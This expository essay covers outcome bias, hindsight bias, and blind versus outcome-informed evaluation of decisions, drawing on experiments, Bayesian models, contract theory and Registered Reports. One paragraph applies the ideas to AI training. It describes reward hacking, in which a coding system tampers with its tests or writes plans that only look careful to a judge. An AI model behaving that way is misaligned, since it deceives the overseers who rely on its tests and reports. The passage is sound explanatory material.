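# The costs of judging decisions without their outcomes, and evaluation designs that reveal outcomes in stages

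## Outcome bias and the case for judging decisions blind

Outcome-blind evaluation means judging a decision without knowing how it turned out. The judge considers only the options, the reasoning and what the decision maker knew. Some medical auditors and professional poker players evaluate decisions this way.

A 55-year-old man has a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him out of a job he enjoyed and keeps him from travelling. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man dies.

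Baron and Hershey (1988) invented this case for *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, setting the risk at 8% after pilot tests so that the choice would look difficult. Operating is still defensible. Without the operation, the man can expect about ten more years, in pain. With it, he has a 92% chance of about fifteen years, an average of 13.8 even when death during surgery is counted as zero years. A very cautious patient might refuse those odds, but the physician was not reckless to accept them. The man's death doesn't change this calculation, which already included the 8% risk.

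Decision quality here means how good a choice was given what the decision maker knew or could have found out at the time. A good decision can still turn out badly. Outcome bias is giving a result more weight in judging a decision than its value as evidence warrants. Some weight can be warranted, because a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can sometimes learn it from the result.

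Hindsight bias often occurs together with outcome bias, but it is a different error, a distorted estimate of how foreseeable the result was. In the bypass case, a judge with hindsight bias decides that the risk must have been higher than 8%, while a judge with outcome bias accepts the 8% but still marks the physician down because of the result. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, gave people short scenarios, told some of them the ending, and asked what probability someone who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities given by people who really didn't know. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) attributes this to people not realising how much the event has changed their picture of the world. Of three replications of the original experiment listed by FORRT, an open-science group, one succeeded and two failed.

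### Five experiments and a replication

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey had to rule out hindsight and fair inference from the outcome. They stated the probabilities in each case and told participants that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. In the gambling study, participants read that this person "had no more relevant information than you are given". In a later medical study, participants also read that there was nothing more to discover. If participants accept this, they can't learn anything about the decision from its outcome, so any gap between their ratings of a success and a failure is bias.

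In the opening experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They were reminded to rate the quality of the thinking. The physician's decision to operate on the heart patient averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap was 0.70 points. The design probably understates the effect, because every student saw both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

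Another 41 students rated similar cases on a scale from 30 to −30 and also scored the arguments for and against each choice. Baron and Hershey suspected that people give the risk of death more weight as an argument once they know the patient died. They found signs of this where a physician had chosen surgery, but none where the patient had chosen it or where the decision concerned a diagnostic test, and they could not explain the difference.

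Gambles leave less room than medical cases for participants to imagine something the decision-maker should have noticed, such as a missed symptom. In the third experiment, a man chose between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Participants rated his thinking 7.5 on the 30 to −30 scale when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. Over all pairs of this kind, the gap was 9.9 points, about twice the gap for surgery on the same scale. Ratings also depended on the result of the option he turned down. When he took the sure money, he scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

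The fourth experiment used medical cases again, with tighter instructions. The physician who made the decision did not perform the operation, so clumsy surgery could not explain a death. Baron and Hershey also discarded ratings from anyone who thought outcomes ought to count. The gap fell to 2.9 points, and participants predicted that physicians whose patients had bad outcomes would be less competent in future.

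Baron and Hershey's last experiment used 111 students in a class on decision making, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. Each student read about a classmate who picked decks of cards for both of them, and a red card won each of them $20. In one version, the classmate first drew from a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of cards and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck is a good one. So the classmate who lost had reasoned better than the one who won, but the students responded more favorably to the one who won. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

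In the opening experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight participants whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. Baron and Hershey concede that some participants may have assumed, despite the stipulation, that the decision maker knew more than the text said. That explanation is plausible for physicians but much less so for a roulette wheel, where the effect was larger.

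The samples were small, and for decades the size of the effect was uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, using preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Each person read only one version and rated the decision on the original scale from 3 to −3. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. When the patient himself had made the choice, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients, and psychologists conventionally consider 0.8 a large effect.

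Those figures may be a little high, because participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate anything, which drew their attention to the result. The figures also come from only one scenario. Unlike the participants in 1988, most of the new participants thought that the outcome *should* count, with the four groups averaging between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said that it should not, and their ratings still differed by outcome (d = 0.64, with a wide margin of error). The standard rule among decision analysts is that a decision should be judged on what was knowable at the time. Most people do not seem to believe this, and a reviewer who has never accepted the rule is unlikely to follow it when asked.

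### What blinding should buy

Neither Aiyer and colleagues' experiment nor the one it repeated included a group that heard no outcome, so neither could show whether success was raising the ratings or failure was lowering them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They asked 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners to rate the care in four written cases, with a good ending, a bad ending or none.

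| Case (quality of care set in advance) | Rated adequate, no outcome given | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 8% | 24% | 5% |

In a fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. In the other cases, the direction of the error depended on the quality of care. Learning of a bad outcome halved approval of good care, while learning of a good outcome tripled approval of poor care, though from a low base. The doctors also showed hindsight bias. Those who did not know how the abdominal case ended put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9%, and those who knew it had ended badly put it at 32.4%. These doctors had no assurance that the case notes were complete, so some of the shift may be fair inference, but probably not enough to explain a doubling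 of the estimated risk.

The most direct benefit of blinding is that luck in the outcome can't affect the verdict, which matters most where the verdict has consequences. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave 62 supervisors descriptions of trainee doctors who had all made the same kind of oversight, settling on one diagnosis without testing for a plausible alternative. The trainees averaged 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered anyway and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, on either side of the Dutch pass mark of 6. Yet 97% of the supervisors' written comments concerned the diagnostic process rather than the result, so someone reading them would have had little reason to suspect that the outcome had affected the score. Evidently, asking judges to concentrate on the reasoning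 is not enough, and hiding the result is more reliable.

Some people already judge decisions blind. Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto, describes how the poker player Annie Duke learned from a circle of top players who went over difficult hands in great detail. Their rule was to describe the situation without revealing what they had done or how the hand ended. *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery* (Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues, 2019) audited Norwegian breech births, some of which had ended in the baby's death. Two obstetricians read the full records, and two others, from different hospitals, read summaries that left out the baby's condition after birth. All four then met and agreed on final verdicts, so the audit shows that blind review is practical but cannot show how much the blinding changed the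 verdicts.

Judging decisions blind might also improve incentives. People who expect to be judged by results have reason to avoid sound risks and to repeat reckless choices that happened to work. Otto thinks bad decisions that turn out well do the most damage, because people are rewarded for them before anyone notices the flaw. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

The best-known story comes from *Winners and Losers* (Merenstein, 2004). Daniel Merenstein was a trainee doctor in Virginia in 1999 when he explained the risks and benefits of prostate cancer screening to a 53-year-old patient, as national guidelines recommended. Another doctor later ordered the test, which led to a diagnosis of incurable cancer. In 2003 a jury cleared Merenstein but found his training programme liable for $1 million. He writes that in the year before the trial he stopped having such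 discussions and ordered more tests.

Researchers were already surveying patients at Merenstein's former practice when the lawsuit arrived. *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer Screening Before and After Losing a Lawsuit* (Krist, Woolf and Johnson, 2007) compared 180 patients seen before the practice as a whole knew of the case with 165 seen after he published his account. Patients reported no change in how far they shared in the decision or in how long the discussion took. Testing rose from 84% to 90%, and the share of physicians who said that they alone had made the decision rose from 3.3% to 11.1%. Krist and colleagues could not establish that the lawsuit caused either change, and any effect of the million-dollar verdict on the practice's behaviour was small.

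The trial is also an imperfect example of outcome bias. The patient's lawyer argued that most doctors in Virginia simply ordered the test, and four physicians testified that they did so themselves. Jurors who judged the care by what most doctors did could have found against the programme without giving any weight to the cancer.

One complaint against blinding is that judges who see only a plan may favour familiar plans, and people who know this will propose them. Another is that the outcome may provide evidence about the decision that the judge can't get any other way. Staged designs try to address this second complaint by having the judge record a blind verdict and locking it before revealing the outcome.

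Developers of AI systems face a version of the same choice. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical score, called a reward, for its behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. An outcome reward depends on the result, such as whether a program the system wrote passes a set of tests. A process reward depends on the steps, reasoning or plan, which a person or another AI model usually has to judge. Either kind can lead to reward hacking, in which the system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. For example, if a coding system is rewarded for outcomes, it might learn to tamper with the tests, and if it is rewarded for process, it might learn to write plans that look careful to the judge but work no better.

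## What a result reveals about the decision behind it

Hiding a result from the judge keeps luck out of the verdict, but it also withholds anything the result could have shown about the decision. The argument that this is a real loss has four premises:

1. Decision quality depends on what the decision maker knew or could have found out, and on how well they used it.
2. The judge sees this only imperfectly. Some of what the decision maker knew never reaches the file, and judges misread some of what does.
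3. Better decisions lead to good results more often than worse decisions do.
4. A judge who ignores relevant evidence makes larger errors, on average, than one who gives it the right weight.

If all four are true, a judge who sees the result and weighs it correctly will be more accurate than one who never sees it. The argument can fail if the judge already knows everything the decision maker knew and understands what it implied, because then the result adds nothing. It can also fail if the judge can't help giving the result too much weight, and such a judge may do better without it.

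Baron and Hershey accepted much of this argument in the same paper that demonstrated outcome bias. They distinguished information that only the decision maker has, information that only the judge has (such as the outcome), and information that both have. An outcome is only indirect evidence of decision quality, as a clue to what the decision maker alone knew. A judge who doesn't know the odds the decision maker faced can reasonably suppose that an event was more likely if it happened than if it didn't. Baron and Hershey think a judge with no other information can reasonably presume that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

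People can also learn from results about the odds in similar situations, which Baron and Hershey illustrate with a deck of cards. Someone who knows nothing about the deck learns what share of it is red by drawing cards, but someone who knows it is an ordinary deck and puts each card back learns nothing from the draws.

### How much one result is worth

A simple statistical model shows how large the loss from blinding might be. Suppose decision quality, *q*, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so about 95% of decisions fall between −2 and 2. A judge who has not seen the outcome gives a rating, *p*, equal to *q* plus random error with variance 1. The outcome, *y*, equals *q* plus luck with variance 4. The judge's errors and the luck are independent of each other.

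With normal distributions, each piece of evidence contributes an amount equal to one divided by the variance of its noise, and these contributions add up. The judge's background knowledge of how decisions vary contributes 1, the rating contributes 1 and the outcome contributes 1/4. The variance that remains in the judge's estimate of *q* is one divided by the total:

- with the rating alone, 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5
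- with the rating and one outcome, 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.444

The best estimate of quality weights each piece of evidence by its share of the total, which gives 0.444*p* + 0.111*y*. The rating, *p*, gets four times the weight of the outcome, *y*. The rest goes to the average decision, which scores 0.

If a decision has a blind rating of 1, the best estimate of its quality without the outcome is 0.5. A poor outcome of −2 should lower the estimate to 0.22, and a good outcome of 2 should raise it to 0.67. Only an outcome worse than −4 would justify calling the decision below average, and fewer than 2% of decisions with this rating turn out that badly. Knowing the outcome also improves accuracy only modestly, reducing the judge's typical error (the square root of the remaining variance) from 0.71 to 0.67, or by about 6%.

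The value of the outcome depends on how good the judge is and how much luck is involved.

| Situation | Variance left, rating only | Variance left, rating and one outcome | Weight on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (rating error 1, luck 4) | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| Poor judge (rating error 4, luck 4) | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Large luck (rating error 1, luck 16) | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.030 |
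| Perfect judge (rating error 0, luck 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the judge is bad at rating decisions, the rating and the outcome deserve equal weight, and hiding the outcome discards a sixth of what the judge could have known. A judge can learn almost nothing from a single outcome when luck has a large effect on the result.

Pooling outcomes makes them much more informative. If someone makes ten decisions of equal quality, each with independent luck, the luck in the average outcome has a variance of only 0.4. The average outcome then adds 2.5 to the total, and the remaining variance falls to 1 / 4.5, or 0.222. The best estimate becomes 0.222*p* plus 0.556 times the average outcome, so the track record should count two and a half times as much as the rating.

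That comparison slightly overstates the value of outcomes, because it sets ten of them against a single rating. If a judge rated all ten decisions blind, with independent errors, the ratings alone would reduce the variance to 0.091, and adding the ten outcomes would reduce it only to 0.074. Outcomes are most valuable when the judge's errors repeat from case to case, as with a blind spot, because averaging more ratings does not remove a shared error.

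Pooling outcomes helps less when the decisions share some of their luck, as ten investments made in the same year do. If half the variance of luck is common to all ten decisions, the remaining variance is 0.407, not much better than with a single outcome. Delay also makes pooling harder. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, discusses AI systems that sort insurance claims into routine ones and ones that need a specialist. An insurer makes many such decisions, so pooling should work well, but the consequences of each can take months or years to emerge. Helzner also warns that the historical labels used to test these systems may reflect luck, since a careless decision gets marked as correct if the claim happens to settle quietly.

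In the model's base case, a judge should start from the blind estimate and move 11% of the way towards the outcome. A judge who moves 22% of the way is exactly as accurate as one who never saw the outcome, and a judge who moves further is less accurate. This threshold is twice the correct adjustment whatever the variances. The case against blinding therefore requires both that outcomes are informative and that judges adjust by less than double the correct amount. It also requires that the initial rating really was blind, since otherwise the outcome counts twice.

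### Hershey and Baron against Lipshitz

If outcomes are sometimes informative, people who use them to judge decisions in an experiment are not necessarily making a mistake. Hershey and Baron, who ran the 1988 experiments, made this argument against other researchers in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992). They held that an outcome can be a valid though imperfect sign of decision quality whenever the decision maker has, or should have, more information than the judge.

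Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rests on "a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent", the fallacy of inferring A from "if A, then B" and B. Here the argument would presumably be that good decisions usually succeed and this decision succeeded, so it was probably good.

That inference is unsafe because it ignores how often poor decisions succeed. Suppose half of all decisions are good, and that 70% of good decisions and 60% of poor ones succeed. A success then raises the probability that the decision was good from 50% to only 54%. If poor decisions also succeeded 70% of the time, the probability would stay at 50%. But Hershey and Baron need only the weaker claim that a success should raise the probability somewhat, which is true whenever good decisions succeed more often than poor ones. Lipshitz's charge is fair against anyone who treats a success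 as proof of a good decision, but it doesn't refute Hershey and Baron.

Lipshitz also argued, correctly, that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether they are biased. In *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) likewise consider whether the field needs to distinguish biased from unbiased uses of outcomes. But anyone designing a review process does need that distinction, because hiding results improves verdicts only if people would otherwise have misused them.

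The legal scholar Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, explains when it is rational to use an outcome to judge a decision. He considers a jury deciding whether a manufacturer knew that its product was dangerous. An accident is evidence that the product was dangerous. If the manufacturer was in a position to know how dangerous it was, the accident is also evidence that it did know. Sanchirico's argument requires that the decision maker was in a position to know about the risk and is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. If the jury could learn exactly what the manufacturer knew from other evidence, the accident would add nothing.

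He sketches an experiment to separate this reasoning from hindsight bias. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and another holds 25 red and 75 black. The experimenter picks an urn by coin toss, draws a ball, shows it privately to one group and puts it back. A second group knows that the first has seen a ball but doesn't know its colour. For the second group, the chance that the ball was red is 50%.

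The experimenter now draws another ball in front of everyone, and it is red. The second group should raise the probability that this is the mostly red urn from 50% to 75%. The chance that the earlier, private ball was red is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. So the second group should also think it more likely that, before the public draw, the first group believed the urn was mostly red. This inference is correct, even though it looks like hindsight bias. A participant who estimated well above 62.5% would be showing hindsight bias.

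Sanchirico thinks that some well-known legal experiments failed to separate hindsight bias from reasonable inference. In one, by the psychologists Kamin and Rachlinski, a city left a drawbridge unattended over the winter, debris collected under it and the river flooded a bakery. Fewer than a quarter of the people asked in advance put the chance of a flood above 10%, compared with more than half of those who knew that the flood had happened. But the city had built the bridge and run it for months, so people who knew about the flood could reasonably have supposed that the city knew more about debris than they did, and the flood was evidence of what the city knew.

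### When the judge has the whole file

Hershey and Baron's justification no longer applies once the judge has all the decision maker's information. The philosopher Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that a result can be informative even then.

Part of his argument resembles Sanchirico's. A long-serving railway employee has seen and heard things on a dangerous stretch of track that no briefing can convey to a juror. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment should make the juror think it more likely that the employee's full evidence pointed to danger.

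Hedden also claims, more surprisingly, that judges can be uncertain about what a body of evidence supports even when they have all of it in front of them. He imagines someone analysing raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer and the other gives 0.001, and the analyst has no idea which is right. Then the exposed person gets cancer. The analyst should now be almost certain that 0.999 was the right answer all along, even though the data haven't changed.

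*Rationality in Hindsight*, by Bronfman, makes a similar argument about predictions. A basketball fan studies the evidence about whether a star player will leave his team and concludes that he will probably stay, but the player leaves. Scientific hypotheses lose support when the things they make likely don't happen, and Bronfman sees no reason to exempt hypotheses about what it was rational to expect. If careful reasoning from the evidence favoured staying, the player was more likely to stay than if it favoured leaving. His departure is therefore some evidence that the fan misread the situation.

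A fan whose prediction is criticised in light of the result still has to answer only for the evidence available at the time. The result merely helps to establish what that evidence supported, so the criticism is not unfair, even though nobody could have known the result beforehand. One might also object that good reasoning about a question should use only evidence about that question, and not evidence about how well one reasons. Bronfman answers with the example of a drug that impairs people's reasoning about flowers without their noticing. Someone who learns that they have taken it should lose confidence in their conclusions about flowers, even if their reasoning happened to be perfect. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, go further and argue that, on standard assumptions, almost all evidence is partly evidence about what one's evidence supports.

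In the normal model, the error in the blind rating includes this kind of uncertainty. A judge has no error only if the file is complete and they read it perfectly, so the perfect judge in the table is rarer than it might seem.

*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) reduces Hedden's case to two principles and replies that psychologists often already recognise both, use them to explain their findings and design experiments around them. It holds that ample evidence of real bias remains. The 1988 experiments support this reply because they were designed to rule out fair inference from the outcome.

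The other reply came from readers of *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, an online essay that extends Hedden's argument to people's memories of their own beliefs. The essay argues that if someone trusts their own judgment but is unsure exactly how confident they were about a claim, learning that the claim is true should raise their estimate of how confident they had been. Several readers objected that a forecaster who gave a probability in 2022 gave one specific number, and that adjusting it later makes them look better than they were. The author replied that the argument concerns people who are unsure what they really thought, and that a stated number may not report this accurately. The essay also accepts that no adjustment is rational when someone is certain of their earlier probability, for example because they had clear evidence of the objective odds.

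So the two sides largely agree about the principles but disagree about how many experiments and real cases meet Hedden's conditions. Hedden also concludes that proposals to hide outcomes from jurors "may be a step in the wrong direction". His argument does not establish this, because it shows that jurors should adjust their view after learning of an accident but not by how much, and he concedes that people may adjust too much. If their adjustment is more than double the right one, hiding the accident would still help.

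### A gamble with known odds

The case for considering outcomes when judging a decision is weakest when a roulette wheel determines them. The man turned down a sure $200 for a gamble worth $240 on average, which was reasonable for someone who could afford to lose. Yet participants rated his thinking 14 points higher when he won.

Better decisions tend to produce better results, but once a judge knows which gamble the man took, the result doesn't help the judge work out how he chose it. His chance of winning was 80% whether he calculated the average carefully or picked an option at random. Pooling the results of a thousand spins wouldn't help either, because they would only provide information about the wheel, which the judge already knows is fair.

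Participants may still have suspected, despite the description, that the man had a tip, but only a strong suspicion would justify the 14-point gap between the ratings. Suppose that a gambler with a reliable tip always wins and deserves the top rating of 30, and that a gambler without one deserves −6.5, the average rating the man received when he lost. If participants thought there was a 5% chance that a man who took the gamble had a tip, a win should have raised this to about 6%, which would justify a gap of only about 2 points. To justify 14 points, they would have needed to start from a one-in-three chance, which seems implausible for a fair roulette wheel.

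Hedden's point about reading the evidence has little force here, since the odds are given and the calculation is easy. It may have more force in the card experiment, where choosing well required some probability theory. Sanchirico suggests that students who did not follow the reasoning could have assumed that their classmate understood something they didn't. If so, their weak grasp of probability made it sensible for them to look at the result.

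### A surgeon who saw the patient

A surgeon's decision is the hardest case for anyone who wants to judge decisions without their outcomes. The file in the bypass case gives an 8% risk of death, but that figure is an average over everyone who has the operation. A surgeon at the bedside can see how the patient breathes, how he gets out of a chair and whether he seems likely to follow instructions afterwards, and little of this is recorded in the file. Sanchirico thinks participants in the original medical experiments may have had such knowledge in mind.

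Invented figures show how much difference it could make. Suppose that 90% of the patients having the operation are sturdy and face a 4% risk of dying, while 10% are visibly frail and face a 44% risk. The average risk is still 8%. A sturdy patient gains from surgery, as before. A frail patient can expect 8.4 more years with the operation and 10 without it, so suppose that operating is a mistake in that case.

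A reviewer who sees only the file should put the chance of a mistake at 10%. That chance rises to 55% if the reviewer learns that the patient died, because frail patients account for more than half of the deaths, and falls to 6% if the patient survived. A blind review would therefore miss a lot here, even though the file contains the correct average risk and the reviewer has read it without error.

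The death is still a poor basis for a final verdict, since there is a 45% chance that the surgeon did nothing wrong. It is best used as a reason to ask questions. A nurse or an anaesthetist may remember whether the man looked frail, and once the reviewer knows that, the death provides no further evidence about the decision. The surgeon may be a less reliable source after a death, and Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were most useful when the decision maker's account was unreliable.

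Bedside knowledge can also work in a surgeon's favour. Some patients look like bad risks on paper but are plainly fit in person. A blind reviewer will mark the surgeon down for operating on them, and good results may be the surgeon's only defence. Because deaths are rare, it takes many operations to build that defence. With the same invented figures, a surgeon who avoids frail patients would expect 4 deaths in 100 operations, and one who operates on the usual mix would expect 8. Chance moves such counts by two or three, so the two records could easily look alike. After 1,000 operations the expected counts are 40 and 80, and the records would be very unlikely to look alike.

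### When people give outcomes too little weight

The correct weight on the outcome is zero in the roulette case, so people can only err by giving it too much. Because the correct weight is large in the surgeon's case, people could give the outcome either too much weight or too little.

Peecher and Piercey (2008), in *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, tested for both errors. Auditors check a company's accounts, and investors may sue them for negligence if the accounts prove badly wrong. Earlier studies found that people judge auditors more harshly after learning of a bad outcome, and many treated this as bias. Peecher and Piercey point out that people generally should judge auditors more harshly in such cases, because negligent audits fail more often. They used each participant's prior beliefs to calculate how much that person should change their view under Bayes' rule,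 and compared this with how much the view actually changed.

Suppose someone thinks 10% of auditors are negligent, and that accounts go badly wrong after 30% of negligent audits and 5% of careful ones. After a failure, that person should put the chance of negligence at 40%. Someone who started at 5% should end at 24%, and someone who started at 30% should end at 72%. The same bad outcome can therefore justify very different verdicts, depending on how common someone thought negligence was beforehand.

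Peecher and Piercey found that people overreacted to the outcome when the correct probability of negligence was fairly low and underreacted when it was fairly high. They call the underreaction reverse outcome bias. They had predicted this pattern from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The pattern appeared in both realistic audit cases and abstract problems.

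*Judging Auditor Negligence* (Grenier, Peecher and Piercey, 2007) puts the switch at a probability of about 40%. Below that, in weak and frivolous lawsuits, people risk blaming unlucky auditors. Above it, in cases that meet the usual civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", people tend to be too lenient. Grenier and colleagues then examined remedies that earlier researchers had proposed for outcome bias. Most of these make people rely less on the outcome, which reduced the bias in weak cases but made the leniency in strong cases worse. A new remedy reduced both errors, but only if people received it early in forming their judgment.

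Blinding removes all reliance on the outcome, so it probably has the same drawback to a greater degree. It would protect careful auditors from being blamed for bad luck, but it would also help some negligent ones escape blame. Sanchirico had anticipated this problem in theory. He argued that if jurors give too little weight to the legitimate evidence an accident provides, hindsight bias may be compensating, and removing it would increase their errors.

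### The informativeness principle

An economic theorem describes when an extra piece of information is worth using, though it concerns setting pay rather than judging decisions. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer (the "principal") who sees the result of a worker's (the "agent's") work but not the effort behind it. The result depends partly on luck, and the worker dislikes both effort and risk.

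An employer who can't observe effort can't require the right amount of it, so he has to tie pay to the result more closely than would be best for sharing risk, which exposes the worker to luck. In Holmstrom's example, a worker repairs a machine, and his effort determines how long it runs on average before breaking down. With Holmstrom's numbers, the employer would pay a flat wage and ask for an effort of 1 if he could watch. When he sees only the running time, his best option is a wage that rises with it, and the worker's effort drops to 0.5. A combined measure of the two parties' welfare falls from 0.75 to about 0.56.

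The best contract in Holmstrom's model satisfies this equation for each result *x*:

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here *s(x)* is the worker's pay and *a* is effort. The left side is the value of an extra dollar to the employer divided by its value to the worker. If the two shared risk ideally, this ratio would equal the constant λ for every result. The last term makes the ratio vary with the result. In that term, *f* measures how likely the result is, and *f_a* measures how quickly its likelihood changes as effort rises. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, so the worker earns more than under ideal risk sharing when effort makes the result more likely, and less when effort makes it less likely.

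Suppose the employer can also observe something else, such as a supervisor's report. Holmstrom showed that the report has value unless the result already contains all of the report's information about effort, in which case the result is a sufficient statistic. Even a very noisy report can be worth using. This informativeness principle also applies if the employer starts with a blind rating of the work and considers adding the outcome. In the normal model, with *q* as the worker's choice, the ratio *f_a / f* becomes (*p* − *q*) + (*y* − *q*)/4. It depends on both the rating and the outcome, so pay should too. In the roulette case, once the employer knows which gamble the worker chose, the ratio no longer depends on whether the gamble won, so paying for the win would only add risk.

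Holmstrom's original proof assumed that an employer who stops a worker from shirking slightly has also stopped every larger departure from the desired action. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) examine this assumption, which often fails, in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*. For example, a researcher might be tempted to abandon a sensible project for a fanciful one while still working full days. A record of his hours would show whether he was shirking, but it wouldn't help to deter him from switching projects. Chaigneau and colleagues show that a signal almost always has value if it helps to distinguish the desired action from *every* alternative, with exceptions only for rare numerical coincidences.

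*The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that limits on pay can also make an informative signal worthless, by leaving the contract no room to respond to it. For example, a worker who already gets no bonus because of a poor process rating has none left to lose if the project fails.

The principle gives only limited support to unblinded reviews. Holmstrom notes that, in his model, the employer already knows how hard a rational worker will try under a given contract, so the result doesn't help the employer find out whether the worker deserves blame. Tying pay to the result works because the worker knows about the link beforehand. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still think that a disciplinary panel should judge the decision blind.

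The theorem also assumes that information can do no harm. The usual reason, given in Duke University's teaching slides *Information in moral hazard* (2025), is that an employer can always ignore a signal that doesn't help. An employer who commits to a pay formula in advance can do that, but a human reviewer often can't. In the 1988 study, participants who believed that outcomes should not count still let them count.

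## What results-blind acceptance costs science

Journals usually see a study's results before deciding whether to publish it, and they tend to prefer clear, positive findings. Researchers respond by leaving disappointing studies unpublished or by p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result looks good enough to publish. Some journals now accept studies without seeing the results, and economists have formally worked out what science loses when they do.

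A Registered Report is an article that a journal accepts before the results exist. As Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, authors first submit their question, methods and analysis plan. If reviewers approve these, the journal gives "in principle acceptance", a promise to publish whatever the study finds. The authors then do the research and submit the full paper for a second review. Reviewers check that the plan was followed and that the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not revisit the study's rationale or reject the paper because of its findings. The format spread from psychology after 2013 and reached about 300 journals within a decade, although a parapsychology journal had used a version of it from 1976 to 1992.

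Registered Reports change what journals publish. Chambers and Tzavella cite a comparison in psychology in which 56% of Registered Reports failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 4% of ordinary articles. They caution that some of this gap may arise because authors test riskier ideas when publication is guaranteed. Even so, 4% is hard to believe as the true failure rate. But in a fuller record, unsurprising findings take readers' attention away from findings that might have changed their minds.

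### Which findings deserve readers' attention

*Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Frankel and Kasy, 2022) models a journal whose readers must choose a policy. The editor and the readers start with the same beliefs. If the journal publishes a study, readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the policy that now looks best. Otherwise they keep to a default policy. Publishing a study causes a loss, *c*, because each article draws attention away from others and top economics journals accept fewer than 6% of submissions. The editor should publish a study when the expected gain from changing the policy is greater than *c*.

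Suppose a government will run a job training programme only if its expected net benefit is above zero. Everyone expects the programme to lose $100 per trainee, with a standard deviation of $200, so by default the government won't run it. A study then estimates the net benefit with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of $200. Because the estimate is as uncertain as the prior belief, readers should now expect a net benefit halfway between the estimate and the original $100 loss. Publishing the study costs the equivalent of $50 per trainee.

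A surprising estimate of $500 would raise the expected benefit to $200 per trainee, so the government would run the programme, and the expected gain would be well above the $50 cost of publication. An estimate of −$100 is what everyone expected, so publishing it would cost $50 and wouldn't change the government's decision, however careful the study was. The cutoff for publication is an estimate of $200, which raises the expected benefit to $50, just enough to cover the cost.

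This rule differs from preferring statistically significant results, which by convention lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The journal should publish an estimate of $250, which is not significant, and reject one of −$700, which is significant but only confirms that the government should not run the programme. Surprises in both directions matter when the policy can be adjusted by degrees, like a tax rate. Then, if beliefs are normally distributed and losses grow with the square of the error, Frankel and Kasy's journal publishes whenever the expected value moves by at least √*c*.

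The training example also shows how much readers lose when a journal ignores results. About 14% of such studies would produce an estimate above the cutoff. If the journal has room for only 14% of them and chooses by result, readers gain an average of $17.70 per trainee for each study submitted, before counting the cost of publication. Publishing every study would raise this only to $20. If the journal fills the same space without looking at results, it is in effect choosing at random, and the gain falls to $2.90.

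That comparison overstates the loss from Registered Reports, because it assumes all the studies ask the same question with the same precision. A real editor can choose important questions and precise designs without seeing results. Frankel and Kasy show that the best rule that ignores findings is to publish studies with standard errors below some limit. Such a rule recovers part of the loss, but the editor still can't tell which of two equally good studies will change the policy.

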